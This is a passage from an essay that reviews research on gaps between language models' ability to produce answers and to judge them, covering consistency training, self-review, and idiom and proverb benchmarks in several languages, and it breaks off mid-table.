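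West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared models with people instead. They proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without needing to understand it, whereas people nearly always need the understanding first. For a task t, let g be a score for producing and u a score for understanding. The hypothesis is:

if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

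where ε is a reasonably large gap. A model could therefore be better at judging than at producing on every task and still fit the hypothesis, as long as people who produce equally good work judge even better.

One test of this had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write answers for 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, summaries, common sense and other subjects, and also choose answers from lists. Paid raters judged the written answers. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern on 7.

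In the most striking result, GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong options were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle factual errors. People stayed accurate even then. Style may explain some of GPT-4's drop, because GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong summaries and people had written the right ones. Raters who compared GPT-4's answers with human ones often preferred GPT-4's, partly for their elegance, so a model that picked the better-written summary would have failed this test.

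West and colleagues also questioned models about text the models had just written. In one story by GPT-4, three friends build a house after years of "sketching designs", and one of them, Bob, sketches a house with a porch. GPT-4 answered that Bob had sketched the house once. The researchers marked this wrong because of the years of sketching, but the story describes the friends in general as sketching those designs, so GPT-4's answer is defensible.

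The comparison with people also has gaps. The human scores for producing answers came from the datasets' reference answers, while other people did the choosing, so the experiment doesn't show that the same people were good at both. West and colleagues assumed, without testing, that people would score almost perfectly on questions about their own writing. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Ananya quotes one of the researchers, Nouha Dziri, calling understanding "a prerequisite" for people to generate correct text. That is plausible for a short story. The potemkin experiments also relied on an untested assumption about people.

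### When judging is the easier half

The paradox reversed when the requests had strict rules. West and colleagues asked GPT-4, for example, to write a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its sentence met the conditions than at writing one that did.

Models also learn to judge facts before they can produce them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open-weight models on ten paraphrases of each fact, without any questions. Every model learned to confirm right answers and reject wrong ones before it could supply the answer itself. Different chance levels don't fully explain this gap, since judging accuracy could be well above 50% while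 production accuracy was still near zero. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, production accuracy collapsed, while judging accuracy declined more slowly.

They also replaced some facts with new versions. The models stopped producing the old answer, but when asked to judge, they confirmed both the old answer and the new one. The new training text never denied the old fact, and news usually doesn't either. An article about a new prime minister, for example, seldom adds that the previous one no longer holds the job.

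GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real data from 2002 to 2024. When a fact had little coverage on the web, the models could neither produce nor judge the answer. With more coverage they could judge it but not produce it, and with still more they could do both. The models reached this last stage earlier for closing values of a stock index than for basketball scores, and they never fully reached it for winning lottery numbers.

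Neither producing an answer nor judging one is generally harder. A half-learned fact is easier to recognize than to recall, and counting words is easier than writing to a word count, but spotting one false name in a fluent summary can be harder than writing a decent summary. Skill at one also does not guarantee skill at the other. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, reports that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to answer them, but that the best answerer was not always the best checker. OpenAI's o3 checked answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was the only model in one comparison to produce any answers that passed.

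### Training on consistent pairs

Li and colleagues tried to fix the inconsistency with a method they call consistency fine-tuning. A model answers many questions and judges its own answers. The researchers discard every pair in which the answer and the judgment disagree, train the model on the rest, and repeat. Nobody has to supply correct answers. The table shows the effect of three rounds on Alpaca-30B. The first three columns of figures are averages over the six tasks.

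| Training | Consistency | Production score | Judging accuracy | Plan arithmetic: consistency | Plan arithmetic: production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 64% | 80% | 71% | 44% |
| Round 1 | 86% | 76% | 87% | 82% | 63% |
| Round 2 | 93% | 77% | 88% | 97% | 63% |
| Round 3 | 94% | 74% | 88% | 97% | 48% |

Training on all the pairs, without the filter, did not improve consistency. The filter probably helps because an answer the model both gives and confirms is more likely to be right. On trivia, the consistent answers scored 10 points higher than the inconsistent ones.

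But nearly all the gain in accuracy came in the first round. After that, consistency rose by eight points while the production score fell by two. On plan arithmetic, consistency was 97% after the third round, although the share of correct solutions fell from 63% to 48%. A judge with the 96% accuracy that Li and colleagues report for this task should have rejected most of the wrong solutions, and if half of the requests were for correct solutions, consistency would have been below 80%. These figures can't all describe the same set of answers, so it is unclear how often the model approved its own mistakes.

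A hypothetical example shows how training for agreement could have that effect. Suppose a model explains 60 of 100 idioms correctly. As a judge, it approves 55 of the correct explanations and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Keeping only the 75 approved explanations raises the proportion of correct ones from 60% to 73%, so training on them may well help, but the training data still contains 20 mistakes. If the model learns to approve everything it writes, its agreement with itself rises from 75% to 100%, but its accuracy as a judge falls from 75% to 60% because it no longer rejects the other 20 wrong explanations.

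Also asking for incorrect answers would expose a model that approves everything, but not one with a firm misconception. A model that has learned "sleep with the fishes" means going scuba diving will give this as the correct explanation, and it might give "to be dead" as the incorrect one. It will then judge the first to be true and the second false. Both judgments match the model's answers, so both pairs go into the training data.

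### Scores for every candidate answer

Li and colleagues tested models only on answers the models had written. But people also use models to judge other people's and other models' work, which may include answers the judge would never have given. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore compare production and judgement over a whole set of candidate answers, using probabilities:

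production score = log [p / (1 − p)]

judging score = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

Here p is the probability that the model starts its answer with the candidate's first token, and P(yes) is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the candidate is correct. The gap is 1 minus the correlation between the two scores. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, the correlation was 0.76 for categories ("a poodle is a kind of…"), 0.58 for synonyms and 0.19 for trivia. The trivia set contained only correct answers, which probably lowered the correlation because differences between right and wrong answers could not contribute to it.

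RankAlign is also the name of their training method. It takes two question-and-answer pairs and trains the model to be readier to say "yes" to the one it is likelier to produce. If a is the probability of "yes" for that pair and b the probability for the other, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −log σ(β [log a − log b])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss changes. When β is 1, the formula simplifies to −log [a / (a + b)]. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 for the likelier answer and 0.8 for the other, the loss is 1.30. If training swaps those values, the loss falls to 0.32.

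Rodriguez and colleagues state in the abstract that the method closes the gap by 31.8% on average, but the results section shows that this figure is a gain of 0.318 in the correlation itself. On categories, Gemma's correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94, which closed about three quarters of the distance to 1.

The loss depends only on the order of the two answers, so a model can reduce it while becoming useless as a judge. On trivia, the correlation for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 0.19 to 0.65 after training, but the share of correct answers for which the model favoured "yes" fell from 64% to zero. Training sometimes made models worse at producing answers too. The share of trivia questions for which Gemma ranked the start of the right answer among its 100 most likely tokens fell from 89% to 45%.

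Consistency fine-tuning had almost the opposite effect. After training with a version that Rodriguez and colleagues adapted for their data, Gemma approved 93% of the synonyms it had produced, up from 42%. But it ranked the candidates no better overall, and the correlation across all of them fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. The approval measure doesn't penalize a model for saying "yes" to everything, so the 93% may overstate Gemma's consistency.

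A perfect correlation might not be desirable. Gemma was confident that a poodle is a mammal but unlikely to complete "a poodle is a kind of" with "mammal", which RankAlign counts as a gap. But "dog" is the more natural completion, and training the model to be less confident that poodles are mammals would make it worse. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises the earlier measure for this reason. A good judge should accept both helium and oganesson as correct answers to "What's an example of a noble gas?", even though hardly anyone would answer oganesson.

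Their correction uses a second request, for an incorrect answer. Suppose a model is 90% sure that oganesson is a noble gas. When it believes this, it names oganesson 1% of the time as a correct example, and when it doesn't, it names it 1% of the time as an incorrect one. The probabilities of producing the word are then 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the first request and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for the second. Their ratio is 9, which is exactly the odds of 90 to 10 that a consistent judge should give. The rarity of the word has cancelled out. In general:

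corrected score = log P(answer | request for a correct one) − log P(answer | request for an incorrect one)

The cancellation is exact only if the model is equally likely to produce the word in both situations. This is unlikely, since there are seven noble gases and countless wrong answers. But if the difference is about the same for every candidate, it shifts all the scores equally and does not change the correlation.

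A correction of this kind removed part of the apparent gap. When the researchers subtracted each answer's log-probability without a question from its score, the correlation for Gemma-2-9B on instruction-following tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44 before any training. The same subtraction lowered the correlation for a larger Gemma model on Python exercises from 0.34 to 0.22; the request for an incorrect answer worked better there. Training on the corrected scores raised the Python correlation to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for RankAlign and 0.49 for consistency fine-tuning. The researchers did not test whether the answers a user would receive also improved.

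### Twelve tests of a model against itself

Generator–validator consistency seems valuable wherever a model reviews its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured it for ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek Chat, and Mistral Large. Each model named the concepts that questions from five benchmarks relied on, which produced 491 concepts. In each of 3,951 test instances, the model then wrote something that used the question or the concept and judged what it had written.

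The 12 tests belong to three families. This table gives the average chance-corrected agreement on medical concepts:

| Family | What the model writes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Changed questions | A question to which "none of the above" is now the answer | 0.47 |
| | A question to which the preceding option is now the answer | 0.61 |
| Reasons | A correct answer with correct reasoning | 0.78 |
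| | A correct answer with wrong reasoning | 0.72 |
| | A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 0.70 |
| | A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | −0.11 |
| Examples and properties | A valid example of the concept | 0.94 |
| | An invalid example | 0.71 |
| | An example with features it has | 0.71 |
| | An example with at least one feature it lacks | 0.91 |
| | A list of valid examples | 0.71 |
| | A list of the concept's properties | 0.78 |

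For the changed questions, the model solves the question it has written, and the test checks whether it picks the intended option. In the other ten tests, the model answers a yes-or-no question about its own text.

In the test of incomplete reasoning, a model had to answer a question correctly but leave out something essential, so that an expert who read only its reasoning could not be sure of the answer. In a second request, it had to say whether its answer was correct but its reasoning incomplete. "Yes" scored 1 and "no" scored 0. One question described a 63-year-old man with chronic lung disease, a fever and worsening breathlessness, and asked for the next step. GPT-5.1 chose hospital admission, cited the man's symptoms and abnormal vital signs, and then said "yes" in the second request. GPT-5 said "no" after answering a question about a girl's knee pain. The average score over all models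 and questions was 0.46, or −0.08 after correcting for chance, which is slightly worse than guessing.

GPT-5's "no" isn't necessarily inconsistent. The model may have left out too little, so that its explanation was still good, and then judged it correctly. Mancoridis and Hitzig audited whether the models had followed the instructions, but their automated check covered only format, and they read just 20 outputs themselves. One prompt also made failure more likely, because its sample answer for a list of examples of "tulip" was "rose, sunflower, daisy". A model that imitated it would have been right to reject its own list.

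The results were repeatable. When the researchers ran 200 instances five times each, a run matched the most common result 92% of the time. But the scores exclude questions for which the model named no usable concept, multiple-choice questions it had answered wrongly, and cases where it refused to write bad reasoning.

### Consistent models and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig then asked whether more self-consistent models are safer. They used 215 physician-confirmed mistakes that models had made in simulated medical conversations. In one conversation, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness and wondered whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety and advised emergency care only if "red flags" appeared. The physicians objected that the urgent instructions should have come first.

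For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers calculated what proportion of the known mistakes the model repeated. A mistake with three concept labels counted as a third of a mistake for each. They then fitted this equation to 440 pairs of a model and a concept:

expected proportion of mistakes repeated = σ(β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × self-consistency)

Exam accuracy is the model's score on medical licensing questions about the concept. A positive β₂ means that, at equal exam accuracy, more self-consistent models repeat more mistakes.

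| Analysis | β₂ | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for similar results within a concept | 1.116 | 0.224 | < 0.000001 |
| Allowing also for similar results within a model | 1.116 | 0.533 | 0.036 |
| Comparing concepts within each model | 0.147 | 0.334 | 0.66 |
| As in the second row, without the incomplete-reasoning test | 0.617 | 0.521 | 0.24 |

A coefficient of 1.116 means that when a self-consistency score is 0.1 higher, the odds of repeating a mistake are about 12% higher. The models that seem best suited to reviewing their own work are also more prone to known mistakes, which Mancoridis and Hitzig call the consistency dilemma.

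The third row shows no tendency for a model to repeat more mistakes on the concepts it handles most consistently. There should be one if being consistent about a concept led a model into mistakes. The association exists only between models, as the researchers emphasize, so the 440 pairs contain far less information than 440 independent observations would. The paper gives ten models for this analysis but also mentions removing Gemini 3, and 440 pairs spread over 49 concepts come to about nine models. Any other difference between nine models, such as answer length or how cautiously their makers trained them, could produce the same association. The p-value of 0.036 is also too low for so few models, and the usual small-sample adjustment raises it to about 0.07.

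A tendency to say "yes" is a good candidate for such a difference. In all ten tests in which the model judged its own text, "yes" was the consistent answer, even for an invalid example or wrong reasoning, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on all ten. Li and colleagues had randomized their questions to prevent this. Mancoridis and Hitzig list the problem among their limitations, and the last row of the table makes it more worrying. They suggest that the incomplete-reasoning test matters because it resembles the medical mistakes, many of which are omissions. But the test gives a point to a model that flags its own omission, and it would be strange if noticing omissions made a model more likely to commit them. A more plausible explanation is that a model that readily agrees that its reasoning is incomplete might also readily agree that a patient's chest tightness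 is anxiety. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simple way to start would be to reverse half of the questions, so that "no" is the consistent answer. Varying the wording would also help, because model judges can be sensitive to it.

The study shows only that, among these models, high self-consistency did not indicate fewer medical mistakes. A hospital that chose a model for its self-consistency score would therefore have no evidence that the model was safer than the others.

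### When a model checks its own work

Many automated systems have a model write something, such as code or a reply to a patient, and then review it before anybody sees it. The review helps only when the model correctly rejects its own work. In the 100-idiom example, before the model is trained to agree with itself, its review removes 20 of the 40 wrong explanations and five good ones. After that training, the review removes nothing. A company that compared the two versions by how often each agreed with itself would pick the trained one.

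A better test is to collect outputs whose correctness is already known and count how many errors the review catches and how many good answers it rejects. The errors should include some the model made itself, because planted errors may be easier to find than a misconception the model also applies when reviewing. Outdated facts need a separate test, because the models in Davidson and colleagues' experiment confirmed old answers that they would no longer have given. A model reviewing a document could likewise approve an old answer it finds there.

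Using a different model as the reviewer may help, especially since the model that gives the best answers is not always the best at checking them. But Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models made many of the same mistakes, so a second model's approval is not fully independent. Consulting a dictionary, running the code or asking a physician can catch errors that both models share.

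## Idioms and proverbs tested with several tasks

Idioms and proverbs make good matched items. The same phrase can appear in a question about its meaning, in a sentence where the model has to find it, or as one of the options for filling a gap. The wording hardly varies, so a tester can also give the first half and ask for the rest. Nobody can work out what "sleep with the fishes" means from knowing about sleep and fish, so a model that explains it correctly has probably learned the phrase itself.

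Some idioms are easier to guess than others because their words suggest their meaning, as in "Every cloud has a silver lining." *Memorization or Reasoning?* introduces MIDAS, a dataset of 64,660 idioms in six languages, and reports four models' ratings of how far each idiom's meaning follows from its words. GPT-4o gave an average rating of 2.7 out of 5 to the English idioms it had understood and 2.1 to those it had not. A model may therefore answer some idiom questions correctly by interpreting a phrase it has never learned.

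Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025.

### Noticing that an ending is missing

In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on ProverbIT, a benchmark of 100 common Italian proverbs. The models first wrote the ending of each proverb, then chose an ending from a list. The list included the true ending in one version of the task and omitted it in the other.

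One proverb begins "A buon intenditor…" ("to a good listener…") and ends "poche parole" ("few words"). The harder version offered these options:

- **A:** "foche canore" (singing seals), which sounds like the true ending
- **B:** "zero chiacchiere" (zero chatter), a literal synonym
- **C:** "molte parole" (many words), the opposite
- **D:** "è chiaro tutto" (everything is clear), a trivial ending
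- **E:** none of the other answers

The prompt told the model to complete the proverb exactly and added that the options had no typing errors. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Wrote the ending | Chose the ending | Noticed that it was missing | Lowest possible failure rate after writing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
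| o3 | 91 | 98 | 86 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 96 | 99 | 73 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 92 | 64 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 93 | 94 | 46 | 51 |
| Grok 3 | 94 | 95 | 26 | 72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88 | 75 | 6 | 93 |

The last column follows from the totals. Llama 4 Maverick completed 88 proverbs but noticed a missing ending only six times, so it must have failed to notice the missing ending in at least 82 of the proverbs it completed.

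OpenAI's o3 chose the true ending of a proverb 98% of the time when it was listed, and chose "none of the other answers" 86% of the time when it wasn't. It therefore got at least 84 proverbs right both ways, so it can't have been choosing "none of the other answers" by default.

The low scores are harder to interpret because "none of the other answers" was always correct in the more difficult version. A model that avoided this option would fail every question, however well it knew the proverbs. Three of the 13 models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, so something must have steered them away from that option. GPT-3.5 similarly tended to avoid "something else" in the arithmetic experiments. The options were always in the same order, so avoiding the letter E would have the same effect. A tester could check for both tendencies by shuffling the options and adding questions that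 the model can certainly answer, such as what follows 2, 4 and 6, with 8 missing from the options.

Most of the wrong answers were synonyms, including 34 of o3's 39 across the three runs and 162 of Grok 3's 218. A model that relied only on memorized wording should have rejected "zero chatter", so the models that chose it had apparently compared meanings, although the prompt asked for exact words. Mensa and colleagues' conclusion that models rely on memorized patterns rather than a deeper understanding of proverbs is therefore an odd one to draw from these errors. But the errors don't show that the models understood the proverb, because anybody who remembers "few words" can see that "zero chatter" is close to it without knowing what advice the proverb gives.

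The written reasoning contains at least two kinds of failure. DeepSeek R1 correctly recalled "Non è tutto oro quel che luccica", the Italian for "all that glitters is not gold", and observed that no option contained "luccica", but then argued that "lucida", a similar word, was an acceptable variant. It had recognized that the correct ending was absent and accepted a substitute anyway, whereas Mensa and colleagues describe such models as failing to recognize the absence. Qwen 3's error was a failure of knowledge, because it misremembered "far from the eyes, far from the heart" as ending with "close to the heart" and chose that option. Qwen 3 could complete only 74% of the proverbs.

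Qwen 3 also gave 14 of its 113 wrong answers after its reasoning had reached the right answer. A score based only on the final letter counts all of these failures alike.

### Knowing what an idiom means and where it fits

Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Understanding*, tested whether models that understand an idiom can also tell where to use it. Their dataset, Kinayat, has 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms from a book published in 1949. For 150 of the more familiar ones, 22 models did three tasks, each with two options:

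| Task | Average accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the idiom that fits a gap in a sentence | 64.5% | 0.29 |
| Choose the idiom's explanation | 78.5% | 0.57 |
| Choose the explanation, with the idiom shown in a sentence | 89.2% | 0.78 |

Every model was worse at filling the gap than at choosing the explanation, by an average of 14 percentage points. Correcting for guessing doubles this difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at filling the gap, with 85% correct, but it chose the right explanation 95% of the time.

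Attia and colleagues call the first task pragmatic use, but it is still a selection task because the model doesn't write anything. A model that fills the gap correctly might still use the idiom awkwardly in its own writing.

The wrong options also came from different sources. For the gap, a native speaker picked another idiom that seemed plausible. For the explanations, GPT-4.1 wrote a wrong version of the correct explanation without seeing the idiom. One correct explanation starts from the image of an empty house, and GPT-4.1's version filled the house with people. A model could reject that from the literal meaning of the phrase alone. Most of the wrong explanations were better than this, with an average rating of 1.72 out of 2 in a sample of 50, but nobody established that they were as tempting as the wrong idioms. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the wrong options.

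The third task is easier because the sentence helps to explain the idiom, so a model that had never seen the idiom could often pick the explanation that fits the sentence. GPT-4.1 drafted each sentence from the idiom and its explanation, and a native speaker changed about half of them. The high score suggests that the sentences conveyed the intended meaning well. When models failed to fill the gap, they therefore more likely failed to connect that meaning with the right idiom than to understand the sentence.

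Attia and colleagues also asked models to choose the wrong explanation instead of the right one for all 325 idioms. With two options, identifying one also identifies the other, so both questions require the same knowledge of the idiom, but average accuracy fell from 76% to 71%. The reversed question is a clear example of an auxiliary task demand, though it affected some models far more than others. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 88% to 55%, which accounts for more than a quarter of the average drop. GPT-4o scored 94% on the original question and 95% on the reversed one.

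### Choosing an explanation and writing one

The same models did poorly when asked to explain the Egyptian idioms in their own words. A model judge compared each explanation with the one from the book and rated it from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.2, between 2 (significant misunderstanding) and 3 (partial understanding). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each chose the right explanation for 94% of the idioms, but their written explanations averaged 2.9.

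The judge was slightly more lenient than human raters, averaging 2.15 to their 1.94 on a sample of 220 explanations. However, the age of the book may have lowered the marks. If an idiom's meaning has changed since 1949, a model that explains the current meaning loses marks, whereas the selection task includes the older meaning among the options.

A mark of 2.9 out of 5 can't be converted into 58% accuracy, because the scale starts at 1 and the average doesn't show how many explanations were good enough. A tester could instead count every explanation rated 4 or 5 as correct and report the percentage next to the selection score. Both figures would then be shares of correct answers, though a fair comparison would still require using the same idioms in both tasks and correcting for guessing.

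Even without that calculation, the two scores suggest that choosing between two explanations takes much less knowledge than writing one. To choose correctly, a model may need only a vague sense that the idiom is an insult or is about money.

The selection scores can also be too low. AceGPT-v2-8B, an Arabic model, chose the right explanation for only 58% of the idioms, compared with 68% for Jais-13B, but its written explanations were rated higher, at 2.0 against 1.7. A position bias may be part of the reason. On a separate set of Arabic proverbs, AceGPT was right 97% of the time when the correct explanation came first and 52% when it came second. The researchers randomized the order in the main experiment, which spreads the bias across the questions but doesn't remove it.

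### Counting the words in a definition

*Revisiting a Pain in the Neck* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on its benchmark, SemanticQA, which covers idioms, noun compounds such as "rocket science", verb phrases such as "take advantage of", and collocations, which are words that often go together, such as "raise an alarm". The models had to detect phrases, extract them from sentences, sort them into categories and interpret them in free text.

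Their first finding is that models are better at detection than at interpretation. This may well be true, but the two scores are on different scales. For detection, they report the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. For interpretation, they use several measures of how closely a model's text resembles a reference. One of these, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If the series has length L, the score is:

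precision = L / words in the answer

recall = L / words in the reference

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference for "sleep with the fishes" is "to be dead with the body in the water". The answer "murdered and dumped at sea" is a decent explanation but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. The answer "to be asleep with the body in the water" is wrong but scores 0.89 because it shares eight of nine words in order.

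Excellent definitions could average 0.3 on ROUGE-L if they used different words from the references, so that score doesn't mean that 30% of the definitions were right. Subtracting it from a detection accuracy of 80% would not show a 50-point gap in ability, even with a correction for guessing. *IdiomX* (2026), another idiom benchmark, avoids the problem by treating interpretation as retrieving a meaning. The answer is easy to mark as right or wrong, but the model no longer has to put the meaning into words.

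Experiments on Bangla idioms show how much the scoring method can matter. In *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?*, Akter, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had eight models paraphrase a sentence containing an idiom, pick out the idiom from a sentence, and choose its meaning from four options. Phi-4-mini, a small model, had the best average score on automatic measures of paraphrasing after seeing five examples. But it chose the right meaning only 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and its answers had the lowest word overlap with the correct ones when it picked out idioms.

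The reference paraphrases may partly explain this, because the researchers made them by replacing only the idiom in each original sentence. In a ten-word sentence with a two-word idiom, a model could match eight words by copying the sentence. Three native speakers also rated 50 paraphrases from each model from 0 to 2. They preferred Kimi K2 (1.44) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.38) to Phi-4-mini (1.15). Their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, but at 0.80 with a version of BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in context.

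How the paraphrases are marked affects how closely the two tasks appear to be related. The rank correlation between the eight models' automatic paraphrase scores and their accuracy at choosing meanings is 0.12, so the two abilities look almost unrelated. When human ratings replace the automatic scores, the correlation is 0.60. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but much of the apparent inconsistency between tasks in this case seems to come from the automatic marking.

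Phi-4-mini remains an exception, since it ranked third in the human ratings and seventh at choosing meanings. The surrounding sentence may have helped it paraphrase idioms it didn't know, but the multiple-choice questions didn't include one.

Automatic marking could also make examples in the prompt look more useful than they are. Liu and colleagues report that examples consistently improve results on free-text tasks but often don't help with detection. In the Bangla experiment, five examples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's automatic average from 0.61 to 0.70, while its human rating fell from 1.42 to 1.33. Kimi K2's automatic average also rose while its human rating fell. With only 25 rated paraphrases per condition, the falls could be noise, but the examples may also have taught the models to sound like the references without helping them preserve the meaning.

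A model judge can accept different wording, but it may not have learned the idiom. In one experiment with MIDAS, GPT-4o rated how well sentences conveyed the meaning of the Korean and Turkish idioms in them. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.78 when the prompt included the meaning and at 0.11 when it did not. Other models had repeatedly got these idioms wrong, so the correlation without the meaning would probably be higher for familiar English idioms. Still, a tester should give the judge the meaning, even when testing whether another model has learned it.

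### Finding a phrase before interpreting it

Liu and colleagues also ran six tests that chained tasks together. In each, a model had to extract a phrase from a sentence and then judge or interpret it, as a chatbot might with a user's message. They report that errors compound non-additively, which they call a cascade.

Some compounding of errors is unavoidable when a model must extract a phrase and then interpret it. If it extracts 80% of phrases correctly and interprets 70% correctly, it will succeed at both for 56% of them if the two steps are independent. To show that chaining the steps adds difficulty, a tester would have to find a success rate below 56%. A better check is to give the model the correct phrase for the second step and see how many failures disappear.

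The scoring of the extraction step also matters, because SemanticQA requires an extracted phrase to match the reference exactly. In one of Akter and colleagues' sentences, the idiom was only the word for "clever", but four models extracted a longer phrase meaning "the roaming of the clever ones". An exact-match score would count this as a failure, although a model could still explain the idiom correctly.

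As the number of categories for classifying collocations rose from two to 16, even the strongest closed models lost more than half their accuracy. Chance accuracy also fell, from 50% to about 6%, but this does not explain so large a drop. If a model's accuracy fell from 90% to 45%, for example, its chance-corrected score would still fall from 0.80 to 0.41.

### The same tasks in different languages

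The researchers who built MIDAS asked models to supply the last word of an idiom and, separately, to choose its meaning from five options. A model had to choose correctly in three different orders, so blind guessing would succeed only once in 125 attempts. The table gives the percentage of successes for two of the four models:

| Language | GPT-4o, last word | GPT-4o, meaning | Aya-Expanse-32B, last word | Aya-Expanse-32B, meaning |
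|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67 | 91 | 80 | 82 |
| German | 50 | 88 | 56 | 72 |
| Chinese | 70 | 91 | 93 | 75 |
| Korean | 26 | 73 | 37 | 50 |
| Arabic | 27 | 73 | 31 | 66 |
| Turkish | 35 | 72 | 33 | 49 |

The four models, tested in six languages, scored higher on choosing the meaning in 23 of the 24 model-language pairs. The exception was Aya-Expanse in Chinese. Many Chinese idioms have a fixed form of four characters, which may make the last character easier to predict.

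The two tasks did not use the same set of idioms, because the researchers excluded idioms from the completion task if their endings were too easy to guess or had several valid completions. They also scored the models differently on completion. Aya-Expanse passed if the first token of the missing word was among its five most likely tokens, while GPT-4o had to produce it in at least one of five attempts. This difference could be why GPT-4o appears to have memorized fewer idioms than a smaller model, and it makes comparisons between the two completion columns unreliable.

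A further test used the same idioms for completion and for choosing the meaning. GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 96% of the English idioms it could complete and 90% of those it couldn't. For Turkish, it was right for 86% and 72%. It therefore chose the wrong meaning about half as often, or less, for idioms it could complete, but it still understood most of the others. The researchers take the difference as evidence that memorization helps with understanding. Another explanation is that common idioms are easier both to complete and to understand.

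The gap between a model's scores on two proverb tasks can vary widely by language. Attia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the last word of 94% of English proverbs and chose the right explanation for 95%. For Arabic proverbs, it supplied the last word only 36% of the time but chose the right explanation 98% of the time. The English results alone would have suggested that the two tasks were about equally hard. Differences in spelling may explain some of the failed Arabic completions, because the proverbs came from 20 varieties of the language.

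The gap may be reversed in Ge'ez, the classical language of Ethiopia. Azime, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *ProverbEval*, an early benchmark for English and four Ethiopian languages, found that models generally did poorly at filling in a missing word, except for GPT-4o in English and Ge'ez. They note that the Ge'ez proverbs were mostly biblical and came from one collection, which models may have seen in training. But when GPT-4o chose the meanings of Ge'ez proverbs from a list of options, its accuracy ranged from below 1% to 59%, depending on the language of the instructions and options. Guessing would score 25%, so the lowest score must be due more to a problem with the answer format than to ignorance of the proverbs. The third task, writing a proverb that matches a description, was scored with a measure of shared characters, so its scores can't be compared with those from the other two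 tasks.

A model that has read a proverb many times can often complete it from memory, yet fail to recognize when the correct ending is missing from a list of options. With a phrase it has seldom seen, a model is more likely to fail to supply a missing word but succeed when given a list of meanings or a sentence containing the phrase, because these provide extra information. A developer building a chatbot for Egyptian users could learn little about these differences from English proverbs. It would be more useful to test Egyptian idioms in the tasks the chatbot will do.

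## Whether a gap comes from the model or from the test

When a model explains a concept correctly and then misclassifies an example of it, it is tempting to conclude that the model never understood the concept. In steps, the argument is:

1. The model explains the concept correctly.
2. Whoever can explain a concept can classify examples of it.
3. The model misclassifies an example.
4. So the model lacks the concept.

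These steps do not fit together. If the model can explain the concept, and whoever can explain a concept can classify examples of it, then the model can classify examples. Yet it has just got one wrong. Something in the argument has to go, and there are several candidates:

- The explanation was poor evidence, because the marker was too lenient or the model recited a definition it could not use.
- Explaining and classifying are separate abilities, so a model can have one without the other.
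- The model can classify examples, but the wording or format of the test, or an occasional slip, produced a wrong label.

Of the possible explanations for a gap between tasks, only recitation directly implies that the model lacks the concept. Anyone who infers a missing concept from such a gap therefore needs a reason to reject the others.

### Wording and marking

Of the possible causes of a gap, the prompt is the easiest to check. Sclar and colleagues (2023) pointed out that formatting can strongly affect a model's score, and Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, cite swings of up to 76 percentage points from formatting alone. In one case described by Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Flaw or Artifact?*, labelling the options "(1)" instead of "A:" reversed the ranking of four models. If prompts matter that much, a gap between a model's scores on an explanation prompt and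 a classification prompt may be very weak evidence of a difference in its competence.

Hua and colleagues suspected that the scoring was responsible. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each, and compared the usual automatic scoring with a model judge that was given the correct answer. The table shows how similar the model rankings were across templates, with 1 meaning identical rankings. Each row compares the two scoring methods on the same models. The sixth benchmark had no automatic scoring to compare.

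| Benchmark | Type of question | Automatic scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 0.30 | 0.92 |
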